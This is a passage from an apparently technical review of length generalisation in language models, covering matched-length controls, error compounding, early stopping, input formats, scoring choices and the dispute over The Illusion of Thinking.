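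Developers of large language models already follow a version of this strategy, training mostly on short texts and then on longer ones, which works up to the new limit. Vasylenko and colleagues tested the released version of SmolLM3, which had received another 100 billion tokens of training after the 4K stage, on how well it learned tasks from examples in the prompt. It scored 78.2 with prompts of 64K tokens and 4.6 with prompts of 128K. Rescaling its positional encoding with a method called YaRN raised the 128K score to 83.3, but the score fell to 57.4 at 512K. Their own best version, trained on inputs of only 8K tokens with dropout and an adjustment to attention, scored 72.8 at 64K and 76.2 at 512K. The released model was ahead by more than five points at 64K, so anyone who stopped testing there would have judged it the better one.

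## Separating difficulty from extrapolation with models trained at the longer length

A model may fail on longer inputs because they are harder or because their length is unfamiliar, and the two causes call for different fixes. Training on longer examples should help if the length is unfamiliar. If the inputs are harder, the developer needs a better model, a format that lets the model write out its steps, or lower expectations. To tell the two causes apart, researchers can train a second model of the same design, called a matched-length control, on data that include the longer length, then test both models at that length.

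### Splitting a drop into three parts

Let S be a model trained only on short inputs, and L a model of the same design trained on a range that includes the long test length n. Let m be a short length that both models trained on. A_S(m) is the accuracy of S at length m, A_L(n) is the accuracy of L at length n, and so on. The drop that needs explaining is A_S(m) − A_S(n). Adding and subtracting both A_L(m) and A_L(n) leaves its value unchanged, and grouping the terms in pairs gives

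A_S(m) − A_S(n) = [A_S(m) − A_L(m)] + [A_L(m) − A_L(n)] + [A_L(n) − A_S(n)]

The table names the three parts and works them out for a set of invented accuracies.

| Part | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the wider training range | A_S(m) − A_L(m) | 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01 |
| Intrinsic difficulty | A_L(m) − A_L(n) | 0.98 − 0.85 = 0.13 |
| Extrapolation gap | A_L(n) − A_S(n) | 0.85 − 0.31 = 0.54 |
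| Whole drop | A_S(m) − A_S(n) | 0.99 − 0.31 = 0.68 |

In this example, L gets 15% of the long inputs wrong even though it trained on that length. It also gets 2% of the short ones wrong, so the extra difficulty of the long inputs accounts for 13 points of the drop. The extrapolation gap accounts for the rest, about four-fifths. If L had scored 0.35 at length n instead of 0.85, intrinsic difficulty would account for 63 points and the extrapolation gap for only 4. The results for S would be the same in both cases, so testing S alone couldn't distinguish them.

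Any of the parts can be negative. If training on long inputs also improves accuracy on short ones, the accuracy loss from the wider training range is negative. If S is more accurate than L at length n, the extrapolation gap is negative, usually because L's training went badly or the two models differ in some other way.

The equation holds for any four numbers, but the names of its parts are accurate only if S and L differ in nothing but their training lengths.

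L also has to train on a range of lengths. A model trained only at length n may learn a procedure that works at no other length, as the low sharing factors of transformers suggest. That model could score higher at n than one that has to handle the whole range, which would make the extrapolation gap look larger.

A high score for L at length n doesn't mean L has learned the general procedure either. It may fail at 2n just as S fails at n. The control only shows that a model of this design can handle length n after training on examples of it.

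### How much harder should a longer problem be?

The simplest baseline treats a problem as n steps, each correct with probability p independently of the others. If a single mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of an exact match is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this is about 90% at 10 steps and 37% at 100. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply even if each step of the longer problem is as easy and familiar as the steps of the shorter one.

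The baseline also predicts accuracy at one length from accuracy at another. If accuracy at length m is A(m), then p = A(m)^(1/m), and accuracy at length n should be A(m)^(n/m). Suppose n is eight times m in the invented example. L scored 0.98 at the short length, so its predicted accuracy at the long length is 0.98⁸ = 0.85, which matches its actual score. The intrinsic difficulty is then what a constant error rate would produce. For S, which scored 0.99 at the short length, the prediction is 0.99⁸ = 0.92, far above its actual score of 0.31.

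For someone who had only S, attributing the missing 0.61 to extrapolation would be a reasonable guess, but it assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. A control could check that assumption.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to a chosen level s. The answer, which they call the horizon length, is

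H = ln s / ln p

For even odds of success (s = 0.5), the horizon H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon about ten times longer, although the last cut raises per-step accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They argue that benchmarks of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

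### When the steps are not independent

Real accuracy can be higher than pⁿ. In parity, for example, a model that keeps a running state and makes two mistakes ends up with the right answer, because the second mistake undoes the first. If it updates the state wrongly with probability e at each step, the chance of a correct final answer is

(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

With e = 0.01 and 100 steps, this is 57%, compared with 37% under the baseline. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will also beat the baseline.

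Differences between problems have the same effect. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 90% of problems but gets only 90% of the steps right on the other 10%. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, as before, but it solves about 90% of the problems at 100 steps because its mistakes all fall on the same few problems.

Accuracy can also be lower than pⁿ because the steps of a longer problem may be harder. The numbers may get bigger, or the relevant information may be further back in the text.

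A mistake may also make further mistakes more likely. This does not affect a score that requires every step to be right, because the first mistake already makes the answer wrong. It can lower the accuracy of individual steps, and performance on tasks in which the model could still recover.

### Running totals with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which little varies except the number of steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn of the conversation, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model doesn't have to plan, because the word it receives determines each step, and it needs no outside knowledge except arithmetic.

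They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion on 100 problems each, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had made a mistake on more than half of its problems by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

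The first turn is easier than the others, though, because the total starts at 0 and the model only has to look up a number and repeat it. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would also bring the success rate down to half at turn 15, so a near-perfect first turn and a short horizon don't by themselves prove that accuracy per turn is falling.

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the conversation went on. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. They got slowly worse when they added given numbers to a running total, and worse still when they also had to look the numbers up. Most of the errors therefore seem to come from keeping the total up to date.

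The decline might be due to the length of the conversation or to the mistakes in it. To find out, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at turn 1, so mistakes were not the only cause. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

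Larger models were less affected by length but no less affected by earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect.

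The clean history removes one cause of failure but is not a matched-length control. All the models were pretrained, and the experiment included no version trained on totals over 100 turns. The loss that remained with a clean history could come from intrinsic difficulty, an extrapolation gap or both. The later totals are also larger. If the numbers are drawn evenly from −99 to 99, the total is typically about 57 from zero after one turn and about 570 after 100. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that training on the task might change their results, and the decomposition would need a model trained that way for L.

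They also gave models many words in a single turn to find the most words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the large models they tested could handle more than six words. With reasoning, the results differed widely between the leading models of 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The last column below shows the error rate each result implies under the pⁿ baseline.

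| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

This task may have fewer dependent steps than words, because a transformer could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which theorists believe a fixed-depth network cannot do in parallel for chains of every length. The results were similar, and without reasoning the models failed to multiply even two matrices.

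Later papers have mostly refined these findings. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) argues against the pessimistic reading of pⁿ. In its experiment, a language model computes MD5, which turns a file into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that depend on one another. If each call were correct 99% of the time and one mistake ruined the result, only 14% of runs would succeed. A 50% success rate would require about 99.65% accuracy per call. The researchers made the arithmetic more reliable by repeating the basic operations and comparing the answers. This raises p, so the experiment is a better argument against assuming a low p than against the formula.

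*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) measured how often the same Qwen3 models failed on trivial steps. The model made no mistakes with a counter that it wrote out, but in the MD5 experiment it sometimes lost track of a round number that it had to remember without writing it down. Two tasks with the same number of steps can therefore have different error rates, depending on what the model has to remember.

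There is also evidence of dependent errors in agents, which use a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools. After a call that departed from the expected sequence, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too, after controlling for the model and the task. But as the paper acknowledges, a hard stretch of a task may cause several mistakes in a row even if none of them causes the next. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the errors themselves.

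### Sixteen tasks tested both ways

To test length generalisation, Altabaa and colleagues trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. In the other half of the study, they trained separate models at sizes 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 and tested each one on new examples of its own size. A task passed this in-distribution test if at least one run reached 90% at size 256. For sixteen tasks, the two tests together come close to a comparison between S and L.

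Four of the tasks concern Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested strings of brackets. Dyck-1 has one type of bracket, while Dyck-2 has two and requires each closing bracket to match the type of the one it closes. In the bounded versions, brackets are nested at most four deep. In three other tasks, called k-hop induction, the model must find the last earlier occurrence of a symbol, move to the symbol that followed it, and repeat this k times. In the graph tasks, the model must determine whether a list of connections contains a particular one, or whether a path leads from one point to another.

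| Trained and tested at 256 | Trained on 8 to 32, tested up to 256 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | All or any of the bits; majority; all or any of a few hidden positions; parity of a few hidden positions; one-hop induction |
| Pass | Fail | Bounded Dyck-1; bounded Dyck-2 |
| Fail | Pass | Unbounded Dyck-1 |
| Fail | Fail | Parity; binary addition; unbounded Dyck-2; two-hop and three-hop induction; one connection in a graph; paths in directed and undirected graphs |

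The models failed the extrapolation test on ten of the sixteen tasks. On eight of those ten, they also failed when trained at size 256, so unfamiliar length alone can't explain their failure at that size.

The correction for guessing is especially important when a study compares lengths. In three-hop induction, short strings often contain no earlier occurrence of the symbol, which makes "none" the right answer. At size 8, always answering "none" would be right 68% of the time. From size 32 onwards, the best fixed answer is right only about 25% of the time. Without the correction, a model that ignored its input would appear to lose 43 points as the problems got longer, and the decomposition would count that loss as intrinsic difficulty.

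Models passed both tests on majority, the task of deciding whether at least half of the bits are ones. Attention can compute the share of ones, as in the one-layer solution to parity, and the model then only has to compare that share with one half, whatever the length.

Parity failed both tests. The models were close to chance even at size 8, so the extrapolation gap would be close to zero at any larger size, but only because neither model had learned the task. The gap is informative only when L does well at the longer length.

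The bounded Dyck languages provide the clearest evidence of an extrapolation failure. Models tested at the size they were trained on passed at every size up to 256, but none of those trained on sizes 8 to 32 stayed above 90% up to 256. The longer strings contain no deeper nesting than the shorter ones, so new depths can't explain the failure.

Some of this failure may still come from compounding errors. In these tests, the model reads a string of n bracket pairs and predicts after each token which tokens could legally come next. An answer takes 65 predictions at size 32 and 513 at size 256, and one wrong prediction makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent and the error rate per prediction stayed the same, a model with 90% exact matches at size 32 would have only 44% at size 256. To pass at 256, it would need to make fewer than one error in about 4,900 predictions. Models trained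 at 256 managed this, but a model trained on short strings may never have needed to be that accurate. The pass and fail grades don't show how much of the gap comes from compounding and how much from new errors at unfamiliar positions.

### Why the two tests are not a strict pair

In unbounded Dyck-1, models trained on up to 32 pairs of brackets passed at 256, while models trained at 256 failed. This negative extrapolation gap is more likely to reflect other differences between the two experiments than harm from training at the longer length.

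| | Trained at the test size | Trained on 8 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tried | One, with rotary positional encoding | 27: three model sizes and nine encodings |
| Sizes in each model's training data | One | Five: 8, 16, 20, 24 and 32 |
| Training examples | 256 to 65,536 | 8,192, split between the five sizes |
| Training steps | 2,048 | 1,120 |
| Runs that could pass at size 256 | 25 | 135 |

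The in-distribution models all used rotary encoding, a common scheme based on relative positions, and solved unbounded Dyck-1 only up to size 64. The other experiment tested 27 designs with five runs each, and only one run succeeded. Its design had no positional encoding and a special token at the start of the string. Dyck-1 can be solved by counting opening and closing brackets, which requires no information about exact positions, so leaving out the encoding may have made this solution easier to find.

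A strict comparison would retrain the successful design on strings of length up to 256. If it did well, the task would be easier than the in-distribution score suggests. If it failed, the longer training strings would have made learning harder, perhaps because their brackets are typically nested about three times as deep.

This problem is less of a concern for the bounded Dyck results, because models failed the extrapolation test even with 27 designs to choose from and passed the in-distribution test with only one. However, the in-distribution models had up to eight times as many training examples and nearly twice as many training steps, which may have helped them.

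Some tasks also differ slightly between the experiments. In the tasks with hidden positions, the answer depends on two or three bits whose positions the model must learn from the training data. When Altabaa and colleagues trained at size 256, these positions could be anywhere in the string, and one pair was 58 and 251. In the extrapolation test, the positions were always among the first 20, so a longer string only added irrelevant bits. Altabaa and colleagues left the three tasks that ask for the symbol at a given index out of the comparison because of a similar difference.

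### When a failure to train looks like difficulty

The decomposition counts every error that L makes at length n beyond its errors at m as intrinsic difficulty. But L may do badly because its training went wrong, and a better training method might have produced a model that solved the same problems.

Parity at size 8 is a clear case. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so a model could pass by memorising them, yet the models failed to fit even training sets large enough to contain them all. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, however, reports that a transformer that also saw only final answers learned parity on up to ten bits. Its experiments tested three learning rates, while Altabaa and colleagues used a single rate throughout. The studies differ in other ways too, but small transformers can evidently learn the eight-bit task.

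Following Hahn and Rofin, Altabaa and colleagues suspect that parity is hard to learn because it is so sensitive to its input. Changing any one of the n bits changes the answer. For majority, changing a single bit matters only when the vote is nearly tied, and the average number of bits that can each change the answer grows with the square root of n. According to the theory, networks that compute very sensitive functions occupy small, isolated regions of weight space, which makes them hard to find by training.

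Another example is the graph task that asks whether a given connection is in the list. Small transformers failed to learn it when the training data gave only the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and labelled every connection as a match or not. With these changes, models trained at the test size passed at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87%. One design trained on sizes 8 to 32 also passed at 256. Because Altabaa and colleagues made both changes at once, we can't tell how much the extra labels contributed, but the original failure was not a limit of the architecture.

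L's accuracy on its own training examples is worth checking. If it is also low, L has not fitted its data, and its test score is a poor measure of how hard the task is. Training L on more data is also useful. On binary addition, accuracy at the larger sizes was still rising with the number of examples and varied widely between runs, which suggests that the in-distribution failure was partly due to training.

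### Matching data, compute and chance

Even if S and L have the same design, their training can't differ only in length. Suppose both train on 10,000 examples. L's are spread over more lengths, so it gets fewer short ones than S, and its lower accuracy at length m may come from this alone. If L gets as many short examples as S plus some long ones, it has more data overall. If both process the same number of tokens, L sees fewer examples, because long ones have more tokens. If both train for the same number of steps, L uses more compute, because a step on long inputs takes more compute.

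The right training budget for L depends on the purpose. A developer with a fixed budget will want to know what L can do with the same total compute. A researcher who wants to know whether long inputs are inherently harder should give L enough data and training for its accuracy at length n to level off. If the extrapolation gap is large under both conditions, the budget probably doesn't explain it.

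Chance differences between training runs are another problem. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* reports 18 runs on Dyck-1 with a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. The models trained on sizes below 20, with the number of repetitions matched to the input length. At sizes 20 to 60 they solved an average of 66.6% of problems, with a standard deviation of 33.3 percentage points between runs, even though a problem counted as solved if any repetition count the researchers tried gave the right answer.

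If a control scored 98% at those sizes, the average extrapolation gap would be about 31 points. But the gap would be −2 points for a run one standard deviation above the mean and 65 points for a run one standard deviation below it. Comparing one S with one L could therefore show no gap or a large one. Averaging over all 18 runs reduces the standard error to about 8 points.

The spread is sometimes narrower. On binary addition, the standard deviation for two ordinary transformers was below one point across 32 runs, because accuracy fell sharply in all of them. Researchers still need to train each model several times to measure the spread. They also have to decide whether to compare average runs or the best ones, since a best run shows only what the design can do.

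### Models that are too large to retrain

Retraining a frontier model on a different range of lengths would usually be far too expensive, and outside researchers lack the data and resources to do it. They often don't know the lengths in the model's training data either, so they can't tell which test lengths are beyond the training range.

A small model can sometimes substitute for the control. Altabaa and colleagues also tested five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on majority with reasoning turned off. None reached 90% at 128 bits, although small transformers trained on the task passed at 256. So majority at 128 bits is not too hard for transformers in general. But the small models had trained only on this task, and the comparison doesn't show whether the large ones failed because of the length, the way the bits were presented or a lack of training on the task.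 With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved majority at every size up to 128 bits.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model on long examples comes closer to a real control, but it also gives the model practice at the task. Fine-tuning a second copy on the same number of short examples makes the comparison fairer. If a developer releases checkpoints from before and after its long-text training stage, these can also provide a rough comparison, although the later checkpoint will have had more training of every kind.

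The control is most practical for small components attached to a large model, such as probes, which are small classifiers that read the large model's internal activations. A probe takes little compute to train, so developers can train one version on short inputs and another on long ones without changing the large model, as in the comparison of Gemini probes discussed below under safety classifiers.

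## Other causes of failure on long inputs: stopping, format, scoring and hidden exposure

A matched-length control shows how much of a drop comes from training only on short inputs, but not what went wrong. The model may have produced the right content but stopped too early, or the problem's format may have made extrapolation hard. The scoring may hide an answer that was nearly right, and in one well-known case some of the test problems had no solution. Tests can also overstate extrapolation if the model was trained on something similar at the longer length.

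### Stopping too early

Developers usually add a special end-of-sequence token to each training example, and the model learns to predict it like any other token. If no answer in training was longer than 22 tokens, the model may learn to end every answer by about that point. It then scores zero on exact match for problems that need longer answers, even if every token before it stopped is right.

Researchers first studied this closely on SCAN, a dataset of 20,910 simple commands and the actions that carry them out. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) trained recurrent networks on a random 80% of the commands, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. When they instead trained on all commands that take up to 22 actions and tested on those that take 24 to 48, the best network averaged 20.8% correct.

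To find out whether the networks were just stopping too early, Lake and Baroni repeated the test with the correct length supplied, preventing each network from ending its answer and cutting the output at the right place. The best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but the design that had done best across all their experiments rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%. Even with the length supplied, the best network's accuracy fell from about 96% at 24 actions to 23% at 48. If its error rate per action had stayed constant, its accuracy at 48 actions would have been about 92%, so neither early stopping nor compounding errors explains the whole failure.

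Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, went a step further and removed the end token from training as well. They also varied the cut-off between training and test lengths. These are some of their results for transformers on the longer SCAN commands, as medians of five runs:

| Length cut-off | Normal test | Length supplied | Length supplied, no end token in training |
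|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| 26 actions | 0% | 76% | 82% |
| 30 actions | 9% | 78% | 89% |
| 33 actions | 0% | 77% | 100% |
| 40 actions | 0% | 97% | 100% |

A transformer trained with a cut-off of 40 appears completely unable to handle longer commands on the normal test, but it gets nearly all of them right when the length is supplied.

The last column is higher because learning to predict the end can also damage the content. The effect was larger in LSTMs, which at a cut-off of 22 scored 18% with end tokens in training and 61% without. Newman and colleagues found that once the end token became the most likely prediction, the LSTMs' internal states stopped moving between the clusters for different actions. When forced to continue, these models tended to repeat the last action or produce unrelated ones. A supplied-length test on a model trained with end tokens can therefore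 understate what the same design could do if trained without them.

Another problem with the original SCAN split is that it tests unfamiliar lengths and an unfamiliar type of command together. Commands such as "walk around left thrice" take 24 actions on their own, so the training set contains none of them, but about 80% of the test commands include one. Raising the cut-off puts some of these commands into the training data, which probably explains part of the improvement down the table.

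Supplying the length helped much less in German-to-English translation. Transformers trained on sentences of up to 10 tokens scored 1.3 out of 100 on longer sentences, where the score measures overlap with a reference translation. They scored 4.9 when the best length was chosen for them. Leaving out the end token in training did not consistently improve scores. Newman and colleagues suspect that natural sentences contain subtler signs of where they will end.

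Errors can also be sorted without forcing the model to continue. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, swap the two letters, or reverse the string. In one set of runs, the training strings had 31 to 40 letters. On longer strings, the models stopped too early when copying or swapping, but what they wrote was mostly correct. The reversed answers contained wrong letters even in the part that the model wrote.

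In another version of the task, the models had to pad every answer to 70 tokens with other letters, so the end token always came at the same point. They still stopped copying near the familiar length and started the filler. Blocking only the end token would not have fixed this. Zavoral and colleagues suggest blocking the filler letters too, but they didn't try it. A correct beginning doesn't prove that the model would have continued correctly, as the repeated actions in SCAN show.

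### The RASP-L conjecture and a retest

A model's rule for stopping can work at any length if it depends on the content of the problem. For example, a model counting from one number to another can stop when it has written the second number. Zhou and colleagues used this example in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, which proposed a general way of predicting which tasks transformers will extend to longer inputs.

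Their proposal uses RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. Each line of a program takes at most one layer, and loops are not allowed. According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer that has been trained to near-perfect accuracy on its training data is likely to generalise to longer inputs if

1. a single transformer can compute the correct next token at every input length;
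2. a simple RASP-L program can do the same;
3. the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

A program for counting finds the two numbers in the prompt, checks the last number written, and either adds one or stops. Parity is harder because keeping a running state requires a loop. In the original experiments, models did well at lengths ten beyond the training range on tasks with short programs, and badly on the other tasks. Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that the trained network contains the program.

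In *Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Cheng (2025) tested the conjecture on many more tasks. Cheng generated 1,382 programs by combining RASP-L operations, kept only the shortest program for each task, and trained transformers on 137 of the tasks. All the tasks used strings of zeros and ones. Average accuracy was close to zero at lengths 41 to 50 and 91 to 100, and Cheng concluded that the conjecture doesn't hold beyond hand-picked tasks.

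One failure turned out to be a problem with stopping. In the mode task, the model has to find the most frequent symbol in the input. Zhou and colleagues had the model write this symbol once, while Cheng had it write the symbol once for every symbol in the input.

| Mode task | Length 41–50 | Length 91–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer written once | 98% | 92% |
| Answer repeated to the input's length | 0% | 0% |
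| Answer repeated, length supplied | 93% | 90% |

Cheng attributes about 13% of the failures in the study to stopping. These occurred mainly in tasks with very repetitive outputs, where the model found the right symbol but couldn't repeat it the right number of times. In such tasks, a model that gets the first symbol right is unlikely to fail if it is given the output length. The other 87% of failures persisted even when the length was supplied, and Cheng found no explanation for them.

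These results are weaker evidence against the conjecture than they appear. The conjecture is about programs that predict the next token, while Cheng's programs turn a whole input into a whole output. To copy, a program of Cheng's kind only has to return its input. A transformer that writes the copy one token at a time has to keep its place in the original, which is difficult when the same two symbols recur throughout. So a task can have a short program in Cheng's sense without meeting the second condition. Cheng lists this difference among the limitations. The thesis also describes its training lengths inconsistently. One chapter gives them as 21 to 30, and the next treats strings of up to 20 as in-distribution, but lengths above 40 are outside the training range either way.

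### Failure on shorter inputs

Length tests usually use inputs longer than those in training. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained transformers on simple editing tasks with strings of 11 to 15 symbols and measured exact-match accuracy on both shorter and longer strings.

| Task | 0–10 symbols | 11–15 (trained) | 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a symbol at the end | 59.1% | 100% | 0% |
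| Remove the last symbol | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Reverse | 0% | 84.4% | 0% |

Copying eight symbols is no harder than copying twelve, so the difficulty of the task itself can't explain the errors in the first column. The models had trouble with strings both shorter and longer than those in training.

Variš and Bojar found the same pattern in English-to-Czech translation. They trained a separate model for each range of sentence lengths, and each model did best on sentences close to its training lengths. Models trained on short sentences wrote translations that were too short, and for the shortest sentences, the model trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens wrote translations up to ten times too long.

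They also joined short sentence pairs into training examples of 51 to 60 tokens. On sentences of that length, a model trained on these examples did about as well as one trained on single long sentences, provided the joined pieces were longer than 10 tokens. No grammatical link in the joined examples extends beyond one short sentence, so much of the usual failure on long sentences must come from the length of the output.

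The transformers that Zavoral and colleagues trained only to copy or only to swap letters mostly handled strings shorter than those in training. Those trained only to reverse strings failed on shorter ones, and a model trained on all three tasks together without filler failed on shorter strings in every task. Answers that were too long often began with the correct answer and continued with extra letters. The models mostly learned to handle shorter strings after their accuracy in the training range had levelled off, so testing an earlier checkpoint could have given a different result.

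### Format and position

Changing how a problem is written can make a model that failed on longer inputs succeed. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the inputs and scratchpads for parity and addition so that short RASP-L programs could solve them, and transformers trained from scratch then generalised well to longer inputs. On the mode task, a badly chosen scratchpad made generalisation worse. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that a scratchpad doesn't always help and that its format matters a great deal.

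To add two numbers, a model has to match each digit with the digit of the same place value in the other number. In the usual format, the distance between the two digits depends on how long the numbers are. Index hints are markers that show each digit's place. Matching digits get the same marker, so attention can find the match by content instead of distance. Markers don't always help, however. Cheng added a different English word at each position in the binary tasks to help the models keep their place, and it made no difference.

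Positional encodings work similarly, but the position information is part of the network instead of the text. In the comparison by Kazemnejad and colleagues, the encodings differed mainly beyond the training range. The best explicit encoding came from T5, an earlier language model. This encoding adds a learned number to the attention score for each distance between tokens and uses the same number for all distances above a threshold, so every distance has a trained value, even in a very long input. Rotary and absolute encodings did poorly.

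Liu and colleagues shifted position numbers at random so that short training inputs would cover later positions. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) develops a similar idea, drawing the numbers at random from a much larger range. In one experiment, a model trained this way on lengths up to 40 reached high accuracy at lengths 41 to 500 sooner than a model with an ordinary relative encoding trained on lengths up to 500. Training ran at 168 steps per second on the short inputs and 22 on the long ones. When training time is fixed, a matched-length control can therefore score lower than a model that never trained at the test length.

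Repeating a length comparison with other formats and encodings shows whether the extrapolation gap comes from the task or from how the researchers presented it.

### Exact match and partial credit

The choice of metric can affect the measured result as much as the format does. If a model has to copy 50 symbols and stops after 40 correct ones, it scores 0% on exact match but 80% on per-token accuracy, the share of tokens it got right.

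Per-token accuracy can mislead too. Suppose the model is copying a random binary string of 50 symbols, and it leaves out the first symbol but copies the other 49 correctly. Every symbol is one place too early and matches the right answer only by chance, so the score is about 50%, the same as random guessing. A more informative report would also give the position of the first error, whether the length was right, and how often the output was a correct prefix of the answer.

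Exact-match scoring can also make a steady decline look like a sudden collapse, especially if the number of steps grows faster than the problem size shown on the graph. This was one issue in a 2025 dispute over reasoning models.

### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested several of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles whose size can be varied. In one, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The models had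 to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were far below the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures came mainly from the design of the tests. One objection concerned the length of the answers. Solving Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimated about 10 tokens per move. The last column below shows the pⁿ baseline at 99% accuracy per move.

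| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost 0 |

The token limit rules out a full list for 13 disks or more, but most models collapsed before nine disks, where the list would have taken only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped early although they had tokens left. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. That would be another stopping failure, but neither side counted how often it happened.

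Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. This shows that the models could state the procedure, but not that they could carry it out for hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues had already put the procedure in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it. The results are compatible, and which matters more depends on whether the model can run programs when people use it.

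The objection to River Crossing is correct. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people whenever there were more than three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a solution exists only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the boat's capacity. With k = 3, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so scores at those sizes are meaningless. But the collapse remains when the impossible puzzles are removed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

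Measuring size by N may make the collapse look more abrupt than it is. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives how the number of moves grows in each puzzle. In the block-stacking puzzle it grows in proportion to N, and in a puzzle with jumping checkers it is (N + 1)² − 1. In Tower of Hanoi it roughly doubles with each disk. As the table shows, a constant error rate of 1% per move would reduce accuracy from 53% at six disks to less than 1% at nine, even if no single move became harder.

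Where the first errors occur is better evidence that something changes with size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If its error rate had been constant, the first error should have come at about the same point in both. The shrinking amount of reasoning also suggests a change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model was unable to continue or had learned to cut long answers short.

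Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles and about the difference between stating a procedure and executing it, but the token limit doesn't explain the main result. Shojaee and colleagues showed that the models they tested, since replaced by newer ones, did not reliably execute long solutions. They didn't compare these models with ones trained on longer puzzles, so the experiments can't establish that the limit is fundamental. They also suspect that the models did worse on River Crossing than on Tower of Hanoi partly because large examples of River Crossing are rarer on the web, which would mean the models had less practice with them.

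### Hidden exposure through related tasks

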